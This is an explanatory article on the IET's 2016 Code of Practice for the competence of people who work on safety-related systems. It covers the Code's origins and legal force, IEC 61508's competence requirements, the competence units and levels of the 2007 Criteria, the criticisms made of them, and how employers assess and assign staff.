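# The IET Code of Practice on Competence for Safety-Related Systems Practitioners

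## What the Code is, where it came from and what force it has

The *Code of Practice: Competence for Safety-Related Systems Practitioners* (the Code) is a 138-page book from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a UK-based professional body for engineers. Employers use the Code to work out what knowledge and skills people need before they design, build, test or maintain equipment whose failure can hurt someone, and to check whether their staff have them. IPESearch's notice about the draft, *Have your say on new IET code of practice on engineering competence* (2015), listed the intended readers as functional safety managers, safety engineers, chief engineers, operational managers, and senior staff in safety and personnel departments.

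The publisher's description of the IET's *Code of Practice* (2016) lists six purposes. Three are internal to the employer, which can use the Code to set up a scheme for assessing people and teams, to decide what level of expertise a post needs (for recruitment and later for appraisal and training), and to help build a competence management system, meaning its procedures for defining, assessing, developing and monitoring staff competence. The other three concern outsiders. The employer can use the Code to show clients that it has competent people and a recognised way of measuring their competence, to comply with regulations and standards, and to give a regulator evidence of best practice, partly to avoid litigation. The Code's weight with a client, regulator or court depends on its legal standing, which is weaker than the name "code of practice" suggests.

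### The basic terms, and why competence matters

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator of workplace safety in Great Britain, defines a safety-related system in *Managing competence for safety-related systems* (2007) as one whose correct operation "is necessary for ensuring or maintaining safety". Its examples include traffic lights, boiler controls, emergency shutdown on an offshore gas platform and fly-by-wire controls in aircraft. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. At a crossroads, that means the signal controller never showing green to both roads at once. Good sight lines and sober drivers also make the crossroads safer, but they are not part of functional safety.

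Competence is the training, knowledge, experience, skill and behaviour that a person needs to do a given task properly. A programmer who writes tidy software for the signal controller may still not be competent for the job if they don't know what happens at the junction when a sensor fails. HSE asks that people have adequate knowledge of the equipment's hazards and failures, are familiar with their employer's working practices, can communicate with colleagues, and recognise their own limits and are willing to admit them. Someone competent in one job may not be competent in a similar one. In HSE's example, a person competent to write software for a vehicle's engine management system does not know how a computer-based suspension system fails. Until they learn, they are not fully competent to write the suspension software, even though they are working in the same industry.

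All this matters because many dangerous failures have nothing to do with worn parts. HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a booklet that first came out in 1995, is an analysis of 34 incidents involving control systems. HSE described twelve of them at length, and according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) the consequences included a fatal crushing, an amputation, gas releases and a listing drilling rig. A news report on the second edition, *60% of control system accidents ‘are waiting to happen’*, gives the primary causes:

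| Primary cause | Share of the 34 incidents |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

Specification and design together account for 59% of these failures, so the faults behind them were in the system before it started to operate, and better relays would not correct a wrong specification.

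The sample is small (44% of 34 incidents is 15), and HSE produced the booklet to raise awareness, so the percentages can't be taken as failure rates for industry as a whole. The analysis is also three decades old, although HSE said in 2003 that its findings still held. The IET calls human error "the most frequent cause of problems" in its description of the Code but gives no figure.

A more basic reason to care about people's competence is that engineers cannot calculate the chance of every kind of failure. They can estimate how often a relay will stick from records of other relays, but they have no such records for the chance that a colleague misunderstood the hazard. Failures that follow from a mistake in specification, design or procedure are called systematic failures. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the International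 Electrotechnical Commission's general standard IEC 61508, states that their probability "cannot in general be quantified". The draft instead sets requirements on how people work, based on industrial experience and judgement, and the effectiveness of those requirements depends on the competence of the people who carry them out.

### From the 1999 guidelines to the Code

The Code's earliest predecessor was *Safety, Competency and Commitment*. The Institution of Electrical Engineers, the IET's precursor, developed it jointly with the British Computer Society (BCS) and published it in 1999. HSE commissioned it, according to the newsletter Safety Systems (2007). *Competency Based Assessment in FS* (2023) reports that the Australian firm I&E Systems has used the guidelines since 2004, and describes them as comprehensive and easy to apply.

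In 2007 the three bodies published two documents that readers still confuse. *Competence Criteria for Safety-related System Practitioners* (the Criteria, or "Blue Book") is a new, retitled version of the 1999 text. It contains the competence criteria, arranged in units for particular functions with three levels of competence. *Managing Competence for Safety-related Systems* (the HSE guidance, or "Red Book") gives fifteen principles for running a competence management system. HSE took the form of the guidance from an earlier railway publication and deliberately left out competence criteria, which employers were to select from elsewhere or write themselves.

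Accounts differ on how much of the 1999 text survived. Safety Systems described the new version as "re-written" to fit with the HSE guidance, while other accounts treat the changes as minor or simply refer to a revision. These descriptions could both be accurate, since an editor can rearrange a text heavily to fit a companion volume without changing the method. The Australian firm counts its use of the guidelines as continuous from 2004, with no break at the revision, which suggests that the method stayed the same and that "revision" is probably the safer word.

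The Criteria then remained unchanged for seven years. In July 2014 the safety engineer Carl Sandom told a mailing list of practitioners that the IET was preparing a business case for revising them. In *Competence Criteria for Safety Practitioners*, Sandom (2014) asked whether there was a general need for such guidelines, whether the existing document was suitable, and whether members knew of others. By June 2015 Sandom was lead technical author of a redrafted text, and the IET opened it to consultation until the end of September. IPESearch reported that the new version was meant to deal with human factors, which Sandom called a frequent cause of hazards, and to suit industries in many countries, because manufacturers now build safety-related systems from parts made worldwide.

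The Code was published in December 2016, though some sources give other years. A bookseller's record for the IET's *Code of Practice* (2016) gives 12 December, and four days earlier a speaker at an IET seminar in London had presented "the new Code of Practice" in a talk called *Revised guidance on competence for safety related systems practitioners* (2016). The UK's Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC) lists the Code under 2017. *Competence Guidelines*, a web page from the 61508 Association, a British group that promotes the standard, dates it to 2015. The 2015 date most likely comes from the consultation draft. As late as January 2016, the IET released a recorded talk, *Competence criteria for safety related systems* (2016), that offered only an "update" on the Code.

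HSE and BCS were partners in the 1999 and 2007 documents, but there is no sign that they were partners in the Code. The bookseller's record lists the IET as sole publisher, the announcement of the consultation mentions neither body, and The 61508 Association credits HSE and BCS with the 2007 documents but describes the Code as the IET's work. Calling the Code "HSE guidance" in a tender or a safety file confuses it with an earlier publication.

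The IET has not replaced the 2016 edition of the Code, which was still the one on sale in January 2026. In 2022 it added a much shorter companion, the *Guidance Framework for Competence Management*, a 20-page e-book for any enterprise with engineering work, whether or not safety depends on that work. The e-book covers the management system only in outline. An employer who needs detailed criteria for safety-related work still has to use the Code or another set of criteria.

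### What force the Code has

No law obliges anyone to use the Code. It is advice from a professional body, and its connection with the law is indirect. Despite its title, it is not an Approved Code of Practice under British health and safety law. If a prosecutor shows that an employer ignored a relevant Approved Code of Practice, the employer has to prove that it complied with the law some other way.

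The Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974 requires employers to protect their employees, and others whom their work may affect, from risks to health and safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". This includes providing safe systems of work, supervision and training. Regulations made in 1999 add a duty to assess risks, and HSE expects the resulting measures to cover training, knowledge and experience. These duties are general, so an employer cannot work out from them what the designer of a shutdown system should know.

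HSE explains that where a legal duty is stated in general terms, accepted good practice may settle what it means in particular circumstances. Good practice often takes the form of standards and the guidance published with them, and HSE singles out IEC 61508 as an important standard. It is not law either, and IEC describes its own publications as recommendations for international use. Curtis (2011), writing in *Briefing* about IEC 61511, the version for the process industries, explained that a company may depart from the standard but must then prove that its approach is at least as good. Curtis, who worked for Siemens, a supplier to those industries, thought that proving this was slow, costly and risky.

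The HSE guidance has more force than the Code. Following it is not compulsory, but HSE states that those who do will "normally be doing enough to comply with the law", and that inspectors may refer to it as an illustration of good practice. This assurance applies only in Great Britain and only to the law that HSE regulates. Medical devices have their own legislation, nuclear sites have a licence condition with detailed requirements, and a firm that works abroad is subject to the law there. Still, this is a regulator's statement about its own inspections, and HSE has made no equivalent statement about the Code. On its web page about competence, HSE refers readers to the 2007 guidance and does not list the Code.

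An employer can use the Code together with the HSE guidance. Under the guidance, an employer must, among other things, select or develop criteria that cover every role in its scheme, then test them against its own work, for example with a pilot study. The Code is a natural source for those criteria and helps with much of that task, but the employer must still show that it assigns work, supervises, monitors and audits as HSE recommends. Completed assessment forms from the Code are good evidence of competence management, but they do not amount to compliance by themselves.

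Some practitioners want the Code to stay voluntary. In the mailing-list discussion that followed Sandom's questions, *Competence Criteria for Safety Practitioners*, one participant argued that no single organisation, the IET included, should become the arbiter of safety competence, since that would turn the profession into a "closed shop". The participant held that employers are responsible for the competence of their own safety staff, and that guidelines give them a starting point for judging best practice. However, this lets two employers claim to follow the Code while requiring quite different levels of competence, so a client or assessor has to check what each one did.

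### The competence clause of IEC 61508

The standard's demands on competence have become stricter over time, moving from "should", which marks a recommendation in standards, to "shall", which marks a requirement. In IEC (1997), the text from just before the first edition, organisations "shall" specify the activities needed to achieve functional safety, but procedures for making sure that people are competent are among the matters that "should be considered". An annex gives guidelines on what competence involves. HSE's 2007 guidance was a little inconsistent on this point. It said that the standard "requires" everyone involved to have appropriate training, knowledge, experience and qualifications, but then quoted a sentence that uses "should". Elsewhere it correctly said that a committee draft of the next edition would turn the recommendation into a mandatory requirement.

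That second edition came out on 30 April 2010 (IEC, 2010). According to Curtis, it requires an organisation to identify everyone who carries out the defined activities, all of whom "shall be competent" for their duties. Before 2010, the binding requirement covered only people who did functional safety assessment, the formal judgement of whether a system has achieved functional safety. The wider requirement was less new to the process industries, because IEC 61511 already contained a similar one.

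*Competency Based Assessment in FS* points out that IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 both require competence but do not specify how to define or assess it. The practical reason for the Code is that a company claiming conformity with IEC 61508 has to show an assessor that its people are competent, and it needs criteria to do so.

The 61508 Association expects a third edition to be published in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Until then the 2010 edition remains current. IEC circulated a draft of part 1, which contains the competence clause, for a vote that ended on 9 May 2025. Voting on the final text of part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) still lists it as in development. Part 2, on hardware, reached the formal approval stage on 29 May 2026, according to IEC's record.

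The final text of part 1 of the third edition of IEC 61508 lists "more detailed requirements on competence of people" as a significant change. The 2025 draft's list did not include this, which suggests that the committee strengthened the competence requirements late, after national bodies had commented. The Code dates from 2016, and one of its annexes relates its example activities to IEC 61508 as it stood then. Once the third edition is out, employers who rely on that annex will have to check it against the new requirements themselves, unless the IET revises the Code first.

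## Defining what a role requires

The HSE guidance begins with activities because "a good safety engineer" doesn't describe any particular work that an assessor could check. The employer lists everything its people do that affects functional safety, including work that comes up only in an emergency, and considers what could happen if someone did each activity badly. It then groups activities that one person could perform into a role, such as procurement, software design or instrument testing. A person is competent for the role if their evidence meets the criteria for its activities.

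A job title is not enough to determine which competence criteria a role requires. One control engineer may only design new systems, while another also changes the software on a running plant. The second needs criteria for modification as well as design.

Where safety depends heavily on someone's competence, HSE suggests looking for ways to reduce that dependence. For example, a plug that fits only one way round is safer than one that a technician must remember how to insert. For activities that still depend on competence, the criteria should cover technical skills, behaviour and the knowledge behind them. They should be precise enough for a clear-cut assessment, and their rigour should match the risk. HSE also recommends making criteria modular, so that an employer can combine sets of them into a profile, and portable, so that it can use another organisation's assessment. An employer may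 adjust its roles to fit published criteria, which will often be easier than writing new ones.

The activity alone is not enough to define a role, as HSE's example of engine and suspension software showed. Wiring a panel from a diagram is much the same job anywhere, but software design varies with the system. HSE's second example is an assessment record for a fictional John Smith, where the context is software for chemical plant shutdown systems. Smith's evidence of turning requirements into a design comes from a car plant, and the assessor notes long experience but "no specific expertise in shutdown system design". A role specification therefore has to state the industry, the technology and how critical the system is.

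### The twelve units of the 2007 Criteria

The Criteria give employers a ready-made set of functions to choose from. Generowicz (2013), of the Australian firm I&E Systems, lists the twelve competence units and their codes in *How can we make better use of Competency Based Assessment in Functional Safety*. The right-hand column below puts each unit's title into plain words.

| Code | Unit | The work in plain words |
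|---|---|---|
| CFM | Corporate functional safety management | Running functional safety across the whole organisation |
| PSM | Project safety assurance management | Planning and controlling the safety work on one project |
| HRA | Safety hazard and risk analysis | Finding what could go wrong, how badly and how often |
| SRS | Safety requirements specification | Writing down what the system must do to keep people safe |
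| SAD | Safety-related system architectural design | Dividing the system into parts and deciding how they work together |
| SHR | Safety-related system hardware realisation | Designing and building the equipment |
| SSR | Safety-related system software realisation | Designing, writing and testing the programs |
| HF | Human factors safety engineering | Fitting the system to the people who use it and the mistakes they make |
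| SV | Safety validation | Checking that the finished system meets its safety requirements |
| SRM | Safety-related system maintenance and modification | Keeping the system working and changing it safely |
| SRP | Safety-related system or services procurement | Buying systems, parts or expertise |
| ISA | Independent safety assessment | Judging the system's safety from outside the development team |

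Generowicz considers that the units cover the entire life of a system, but their titles leave some doubt. HSE's list of likely topics for criteria includes installation and commissioning, operation, and decommissioning, none of which has its own unit. Elements inside other units may cover them, but an employer whose staff mainly install or operate equipment should check this element by element and write extra criteria if it finds a gap.

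### Inside one unit: software realisation

Each unit consists of elements, which are either tasks or attributes. Software realisation has seven tasks, which cover a program's development from requirement to test. The signal controller at a crossroads, which must never show green to both roads, illustrates what each task might involve.

The engineer first interprets the safety requirements (SSR1), for example by working out whether the rule about green lights also holds while the controller restarts after a power cut. The engineer then turns the requirements into a design (SSR2), which might include a routine that checks every change of lights before it reaches the lamps. Next, the engineer analyses the design (SSR3), looking for a sequence of events that would get past the check. After writing the code (SSR4), the engineer analyses it (SSR5) for errors such as a timer that runs past its limit.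 Finally, the engineer specifies the tests (SSR6), which ought to include a failed sensor, and runs them (SSR7).

Coding is only one of the seven tasks, and four of the others are ways of checking the work. An employer that recruits on programming ability alone has evidence for SSR4 and little else. The title of SSR1, "Interpreting Given Safety Requirements", implies that someone else has written the requirements, which is work covered by the SRS unit. Inadequate specification was the most common primary cause in HSE's analysis of control system incidents, so a team whose profile contains only SSR has no criteria for the work that went wrong most often.

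The four attributes are knowledge of software safety regulations and standards (SSR8), knowledge of the application domain (SSR9), team working (SSR10) and openness (SSR11). Under SSR9, the assessor would ask whether a programmer understands junctions as well as code. Openness presumably includes admitting mistakes and the limits of one's knowledge, which HSE also expects of a competent person.

One person need not meet all eleven elements. An employer could give a tester a profile of SSR6 and SSR7 plus the attributes, and assign the design tasks to a colleague.

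### The three levels

Generowicz reproduces the definitions of the three levels of competence. A supervised practitioner knows enough about good practice to work on the tasks without placing "an excessive burden" on the practitioner or expert who checks the results. People can enter this level without experience of safety-related projects, so the assessor may have to rely on evidence of technical skill from other work.

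A practitioner has enough knowledge and demonstrated experience to work without detailed supervision, and keeps up with developments in their own area.

An expert understands why people do things in certain ways and has the managerial skill to take overall responsibility for a task or function. Experts also know how systems and earlier safety management arrangements have failed. They can work in novel situations and handle many problems under pressure without endangering safety. Because the definition includes managerial skill, an excellent analyst who has never managed anyone would struggle to meet it.

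Each element has its own criterion for each level. Element PSM1, "Defining the scope of the project", covers finding and evaluating information about a project's scope, objectives, context and significance for safety. A supervised practitioner must be able to identify the main categories of information and describe how to obtain and evaluate it. A practitioner must use records such as design documents, working notes and minutes to show how people collected that information for real projects.

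The expert's criterion for PSM1 is identical to the practitioner's, so an employer learns no more from an "expert" rating on this element than from a "practitioner" rating. The difference between the two has to come from other elements or from the general definitions. An employer that wants an expert to scope its projects should write down what more it expects, such as experience of scoping an unfamiliar kind of project.

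I&E Systems changed the levels when it built its own scheme. Its four levels are basic, normal, senior and lead, and they differ mainly in how much guidance people need, how routine their work is and how much responsibility they have for other people. Each project's activities map to units or elements, and the project manager confirms that the people who will be accountable for those activities have the right competence. People who work under supervision may not sign documents as approved.

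### What the 2016 Code kept

The unit codes and level names above come from the 2007 edition. The contents list of the IET's 2016 Code shows the same basic method in four steps: define activities and criteria, specify the competence each activity needs, assess people, and compare their profiles with those of the activities. The Code then gives a worked example. Its annexes label the safety activities and safety competence criteria as "example", which suggests that the IET expects employers to adapt them.

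The new edition still grades people in some way, since the IET advertises "clear levels of expertise". But no public description of the Code names its activities or levels, so nobody can confirm without the book whether the twelve units keep their old names, whether the IET added any, or whether there are still three levels. During the consultation, IPESearch reported a new emphasis on human factors, but this doesn't show that the IET added a unit, because the 2007 edition already had one for human factors. Anyone who reads "SSR, practitioner" in a tender or staff record needs to know which edition it refers to.

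### A worked profile: the independent safety assessor

An independent safety assessor is a person outside the development team who judges whether a system's safety requirements are adequate and whether the system meets them. The role shows how a profile can combine several units. The ISA Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013) selects from the Criteria as follows.

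| Area of competence | Units and elements from the Criteria |
|---|---|
| Safety techniques | HRA, SRS and SV; PSM1 to PSM5 |
| Principles of safety | ISA13 and ISA14 |
| Assessment and auditing | ISA1 to ISA6 |
| General skills | ISA8, producing assessment reports |
| Behaviour | ISA7, ISA9 to ISA12 and ISA15; PSM6 to PSM13 |
| Other engineering disciplines | SAD, HF, SHR and SSR; CFM9, assuring competency |
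| Domain, application or technology | None |
| Law and standards | None |

The profile uses all of the twelve units except maintenance and procurement. For the last two rows, the framework gives examples instead of elements, such as railway signalling, nuclear waste disposal, IEC 61508 and the Health and Safety at Work Act. Whoever specifies the role has to fill in these rows.

Suppose a railway needs an assessor for a new signalling system that relies heavily on software. The railway would first describe how novel, complex and critical the system is, how the supplier is developing it, and the environment it will operate in. It would then use that description to choose the relevant rows. SSR would matter a great deal here, and the railway would add knowledge of signalling and of the railway safety standard EN 50126. Next, it would set a level for each item. The Criteria supply levels for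 their own elements, but the railway must define its own where none exist, as with signalling. Under the framework, a lead assessor, who is responsible for the whole assessment, should have higher levels, plus either a set number of years in the domain or a qualification such as Chartered Engineer. If a team does the assessment, its members must have the required competence between them.

The assessor doesn't need to be able to perform every task in the profile. The ISA Working Group gives the example of HAZOP, a structured group study of how a process could depart from its intended operation. An assessor may only need to understand such a study, not run one. This is sensible, but it makes "practitioner in HRA" too general a requirement for this role. The railway should state which tasks the assessor must perform and which they need only understand.

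The framework advises would-be assessors to start by measuring themselves against ISA1 to ISA14, but its table continues to ISA15, which covers professional standing and personal integrity. Clients don't usually specify behaviour when they buy an assessor's services, so integrity could be left out of the profile altogether. That would be a serious omission, because an assessor's job is to resist pressure from a project.

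### Rae's objections to the design

When Sandom asked in 2014 whether the Criteria were suitable in their current form, Andrew Rae of the University of York said firmly that they were not. Rae had studied them during discussions with the Safety and Reliability Society about accrediting practitioners and courses.

Rae's main complaint was that the three levels, from supervised practitioner to expert, are "unworkable", because what matters is whether a person can do specific tasks. Rae illustrated this with a made-up technique called "flobbing", to avoid existing controversies. The levels put several separate competences on one scale: performing flobbing, teaching it or writing guidelines on it, being an informed customer for it, and reviewing someone else's use of it. People acquire and demonstrate each of these differently.

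The Criteria partly separate these competences, since procurement and independent assessment have their own units. But they separate them by function, and Rae was talking about individual techniques. In a later message to Sandom, Rae gave the example of fault tree analysis, in which an engineer works backwards from a dangerous event to the combinations of faults that could cause it. One company certifies an employee as a practitioner in the technique. A second company wants someone who can read fault trees, explain the notation and describe the method's strengths and weaknesses, but it can't tell from the certificate whether the employee is suitable. The certificate therefore lacks the portability that HSE recommends, and I think Rae is right that a level alone is nearly useless outside the organisation that awarded it. The remedy is to keep the level but always record the specific tasks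 behind it.

Another participant's experience supports this. The participant told Sandom that a panel on one project scored people on competences specific to that project, and that the scores distinguished those who could work unsupervised from those who could review their peers' work. The regulator also wanted separate evidence of competence in designing an overhead electrical structure and in testing it, even though the engineers doing each job might hold the same degrees.

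Rae also argued that the Criteria don't adequately separate general safety skills, knowledge of the domain, and knowledge of the safety techniques particular to that domain. This is only partly fair, because software realisation has an element for domain knowledge, and the assessors' framework gives domain knowledge its own row. But neither the Criteria nor the framework has a separate place for techniques particular to a domain. An employer can list those techniques separately in each role, so that when an engineer moves from railways to chemical plants, it is clear which parts of the old assessment still apply.

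Sandom replied to these two complaints by defending guidelines in general as a starting point, without addressing the design of the levels. Sandom's warning about a "closed shop" concerned enforced schemes such as the one the Safety and Reliability Society favoured. Rae agreed that nobody should set themselves up as the arbiter of safety competence, but saw a wide middle ground between that and generic advice. Rae wanted a standard set of well-written competences, with suggestions on how to acquire and demonstrate them, from which each company could choose. Mike Ellims, another participant, told Sandom that the Criteria, however flawed, at least existed, and that they helped to convince managers new to the field that the work might need particular skills.

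After Sandom's reply, Rae still objected that in many cases people cannot qualify for a level without already doing work that requires competence at that level, so they must either act beyond their competence or never progress.

Supervised work answers this objection well at the lower levels. A newcomer can qualify as a supervised practitioner on evidence from ordinary projects, then collect the records needed to qualify as a practitioner by doing safety work that someone else checks. PSM1 helps because it covers how people gathered information on projects in the organisation or industry, and doesn't require the candidate to have been in charge. HSE also allows a person with minor shortfalls to perform a very similar role under closer supervision.

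The step from practitioner to expert is harder. An expert takes overall responsibility for the work, but under HSE's description of supervision, the supervisor may need to take that responsibility. A practitioner can't fully demonstrate that they can take it while someone else is doing so for them. An employer can reduce the gap by putting the practitioner in charge of one part of a project, or by adding a level in between, as I&E Systems did with "senior". A small firm with no expert would have to bring someone in to supervise the step.

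It is uncertain how far the 2016 revision dealt with these complaints. Sandom, the lead technical author, moved towards part of Rae's position during the work. The abstract of Sandom (2015), *Competence Considerations for Systems Safety*, describes competence criteria as "unique for different systems". This fits Rae's view that each company must choose its own criteria, as do the Code's "example" activities and criteria. Specifying competence for each activity could also meet the complaint about doing, teaching, buying and reviewing, if the activities are narrow enough. But the levels remain in some form, and there is no public evidence that the IET changed how people move between them. The added detail has also had a drawback, as The 61508 Association reports that many people found the Code daunting and advises readers to take the parts they need.

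Employers can address the problem of progression without waiting for the IET. Rae advised anyone who must have levels to write criteria for how people move between them. For each element in a role, that means stating what work a person may do under supervision, who will supervise it, and which results will count towards the next level.

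## Assessing people and keeping the scheme running

Once an employer has criteria for each role, someone has to assess people against them, and keep doing so as the people and the work change. HSE's 2007 guidance divides this process into four phases containing fifteen principles.

| Phase | Principles | What the employer does |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 1 | Decides which activities the scheme covers, according to risk |
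| Design | 2–3 | Chooses criteria and writes procedures |
| Operate | 4–6 | Recruits, assesses and develops people |
| Operate | 7–9 | Assigns work, monitors people and responds to failures |
| Operate | 10–11 | Checks managers, assessors and suppliers |
| Operate | 12–13 | Keeps records and watches for changes |
| Audit and review | 14–15 | Finds out whether the scheme works and improves it |

HSE expects employers to match the effort and formality of their schemes to the risk from incompetent work. That risk affects how often an employer reassesses people, how closely it supervises them, whether it uses independent assessors and how much it writes down. A five-person firm that services boiler controls could probably keep its whole scheme in a spreadsheet. HSE wants every employer to have one competent person, senior enough for the role, running the scheme, and suggests fitting it in with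 existing procedures such as quality management and staff reviews.

### Planning an assessment and gathering evidence

The assessor plans each assessment with the candidate. They agree when it will happen, which criteria it will cover, how the assessor will judge the candidate's competence, and how the result could affect the candidate's work. They also agree the context, including the industry, the technology and the safety integrity level (SIL), which is IEC 61508's scale from 1 to 4 for how dependable a safety function has to be. The assessor should be as impartial as possible. This is hard in a small firm, where the only other person who understands the work may be the candidate's manager.

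In *Competency management for machinery safety*, Anderson (2008) lists documents, witness testimony, spoken answers, observation, skill tests and project work as forms of evidence. Anderson managed the competence scheme at Pilz, a machinery safety company. Generowicz finds that the evidence for engineers usually comes from documents they produced in their normal work. HSE also tells assessors to collect evidence of earlier shortfalls and any later improvement, which candidates may well leave out if they compile their own files.

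Generowicz gives seven rules of evidence. Evidence must be valid (relevant to the criteria and to the industry and technology in question), sufficient to cover all the criteria, authentic (verifiably the candidate's own work), reliable (consistent and repeatable), and current (usually from recent years). The other two rules, flexibility and fairness, concern the assessor, who may accept different kinds of evidence but must not discriminate unfairly or be too pedantic.

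Authenticity is often hard to judge because teams write most engineering documents. A design specification for a traffic signal controller may have only one engineer's name on it even though it contains ideas from three. The assessor can ask why the candidate rejected an alternative design, a question that someone who only typed up the document will struggle to answer.

All this takes time, and engineers may resent it. *Competence Matters More than Knowledge*, by Hessami and Moore, reported in 2007 that staff were reluctant to do extra work to prove that they were doing their jobs properly. Senior assessors were also likely to be scarce, and if a candidate assembled a large file and then waited months for a verdict, other people heard about it and were discouraged. At the engineering consultancy Atkins, where Hessami and Moore worked, they dealt with this by gathering evidence by email. The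 assessor sends a short question that begins "Please describe how you did", and the candidate replies with a few sentences and some recent documents. A final discussion confirms that the work is genuine.

Hessami and Moore expected this to take the candidate and the assessor no more than 15 to 30 minutes a week each over three to six months, or about 3 to 13 hours per person. They did not report how many engineers finished the process, so this figure is best read as a target. They used other occupational standards, not the Criteria, but the method would suit any criteria that describe tasks. For practical work such as installation, they thought it more accurate to watch the person do the job.

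### Why a certificate is not enough

HSE advises employers against using certificates or qualifications in place of their own assessment, but accepts them as evidence that can reduce the work. Employers should ask whether the test behind a certificate came straight after a course, in which case it may show only short-term memory. They should also ask whether the test covered real experience and behaviour, and whether its context and criteria match the job.

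TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company, offers a well-known certificate called Functional Safety Engineer. Generowicz wrote in 2013 that candidates typically took a three-day course and sat the exam on the fourth day. They also needed an engineering degree or equivalent and three years' experience in functional safety, so the certificate showed more than recall of the course material. But an employer still wouldn't know from the certificate what the candidate had done in those three years, or how well.

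According to Generowicz, who holds TÜV Rheinland's higher "Expert" certificate, an exam can test whether someone understands the standards and can calculate how likely a safety function is to fail when needed. It cannot practicably test whether they can write robust software, judge how far to trust failure data, lead a team, or get complete requirements from a client. That last ability matters a great deal because many of the control system incidents in HSE's analysis began with a poor specification. An employer can reasonably trust a certificate holder's calculations and focus the assessment on the skills an exam can't test.

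Peer registration also has limits. The 61508 Association's *CASS Assessors* describes a register of functional safety assessors. They must be well known within the association and have a proposer and a referee, and a panel or peer reviews their knowledge and experience. However, the association states that the register is not a competence certification scheme.

### John Smith's assessment

HSE's fictional John Smith, an experienced designer with no expertise in shutdown systems, is a good test of these rules. He designs software for programmable logic controllers, the rugged computers that run industrial machinery. He is being assessed for a job designing software for SIL 2 or 3 shutdown systems that use duplicated or triplicated controllers in chemical and petrochemical plants. The assessor is looking at one task, turning requirements into a design.

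Smith presents a design specification for sequence control in a car plant, where the controller takes machinery through a series of steps. Smith can identify the constraints on such a design, including the need to check the safety conditions in every state, and can show that the design followed company procedures and explain how to test it.

This evidence is good but only partly valid, because it comes from another kind of system. A sequence controller works all day, so a fault tends to stop the line and get noticed. A shutdown system may sit idle for years until the plant becomes dangerous, and a fault can stay hidden until then. A designer who has only worked on sequences may not think to provide for regular testing, or may not know what the system should do when one of three controllers disagrees with the others.

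I'd judge Smith competent to design shutdown software under supervision, though HSE doesn't give a verdict. An assessor can record this judgment because HSE's list of what to record includes any restrictions and an action plan, along with the criteria met, the context, departures from the normal procedure, the period of validity and the assessor's name. Smith's record might restrict shutdown work to supervised designs, plan two of them, and set a reassessment in a year. Smith should get a copy to show other people and to know which work to turn down.

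HSE sets no standard period for which a competence assessment stays valid, since this depends on the person and the work, but it expects employers to reconsider an assessment whenever the person's responsibilities or the context of their work changes. STFC's *Training and Competency Requirements* (2023), the internal rules of a British research body, require a review of designers, testers and maintainers before they start the relevant work and at least every five years. Operators also need a review after a major change or a long period without operation. Five years is a long time for a software designer whose tools change every year, so an employer should treat it as a maximum.

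### Assigning the work

Employers should give people only work they have been assessed as competent to do, and HSE wants staff to have the power to refuse any other work. In an invented example, a firm is replacing the software of a shutdown system at a chemical plant. It has assessed its three engineers for this kind of system using the levels in the Criteria.

| Activity (invented example) | Level required | Asha | Ben | Carla | First plan |
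|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specify safety requirements | Practitioner | Expert | Not assessed | Not assessed | Asha |
| Design the software | Practitioner | Not assessed | Supervised practitioner | Practitioner | Ben (gap) |
| Test the software | Practitioner | Not assessed | Practitioner | Practitioner | Carla |
| Validate the finished system | Practitioner | Practitioner | Not assessed | Supervised practitioner | Asha |

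Ben has tested shutdown software for years but, like John Smith, has designed software only for car plants. The firm has three ways to address his lack of experience in designing shutdown software.

Carla could supervise Ben. She would check the design and probably take responsibility for it, and Ben would gain the experience he lacks. But Carla would then be testing a design she had already approved and might miss the same mistake twice, so the firm would need another tester.

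Training would help Ben with the theory of shutdown systems, but a course cannot give him experience of designing one. He would still need supervision at first, and the project might have to wait.

The firm could also swap Ben and Carla. Both meet the required level in their new tasks, and a different person still tests the design. This costs nothing and works at once, so it is the best choice for this project. But Ben gets no closer to becoming a practitioner in design, which is the trap Rae complained about. The firm should therefore plan a supervised design for him on the next project and find someone else to test it.

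### Monitoring, suppliers and audit

HSE's reason for continued monitoring is that competent people can lose their competence without noticing, because good practice changes or bad habits develop in routine work. Warning signs include repeated mistakes, low morale and a colleague's remark that somebody is out of practice. Employers can also use appraisals, but HSE warns them not to let the scheme seem punitive. Engineers who expect punishment will hide limitations that the employer needs to know about.

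When someone fails to perform competently, HSE asks the employer to find out why before deciding what to do. The cause may be pressure to cut corners, poor leadership, illness or fatigue. It may also be the scheme itself, for example if the criteria were unclear or a manager gave the work to someone nobody had assessed. If Ben misses a fault because the project manager halved the time for testing, retraining him would achieve little. The employer should record that he was not to blame and deal with the time pressure. If his competence had fallen short, the employer would update his record and then reassign him or supervise him more closely.

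The same standard applies to suppliers' staff. An employer can bring them into its own scheme, obtain evidence that the supplier has an effective one, or split the tasks with the supplier. In each case the employer must still satisfy itself that the people are competent. The *Functional safety handbook* from ABB, a large supplier of safety systems, says many clients handle this badly. It describes contracts with one-line demands such as "must have competent people", which the people who wrote them often can't explain. A client would do better to name the activities, context and competence levels it requires and ask to see the assessment records.

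Assessors and scheme managers need their own criteria and regular assessment. Anderson thinks assessors need not be experts in the work, since they can call on expert witnesses, but Hessami and Moore want them to be competent in the occupation at the candidate's level as well as qualified to assess. John Smith's case supports the stricter rule, because an assessor who knew nothing about shutdown systems could easily have accepted the car plant design and wouldn't have known that an expert witness was needed.

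HSE extends the principles to directors, because decisions about money and staffing also affect safety. Its inspectors take an interest in this, and HSE's *Question set* on competence assurance at major hazard sites asks whether safety-critical roles include managers and covers the competence of those who run the scheme. The employer should also audit the scheme, and senior managers should review it regularly, perhaps once a year. An auditor will learn little by only counting completed forms, compared with picking one safety decision from a project, finding out who made it, and checking what that person's assessment allowed on that date.

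### Who uses the Criteria

The most detailed public account of the Criteria in use comes from I&E Systems, which adopted them in 2004. Each engineer there uses an evidence sheet to assess themselves and claim elements of competence. A qualified assessor then reviews the evidence and decides the level. Self-assessment saves the assessor time, but people who don't know their own limits will claim too much, so the scheme depends on the assessor's review.

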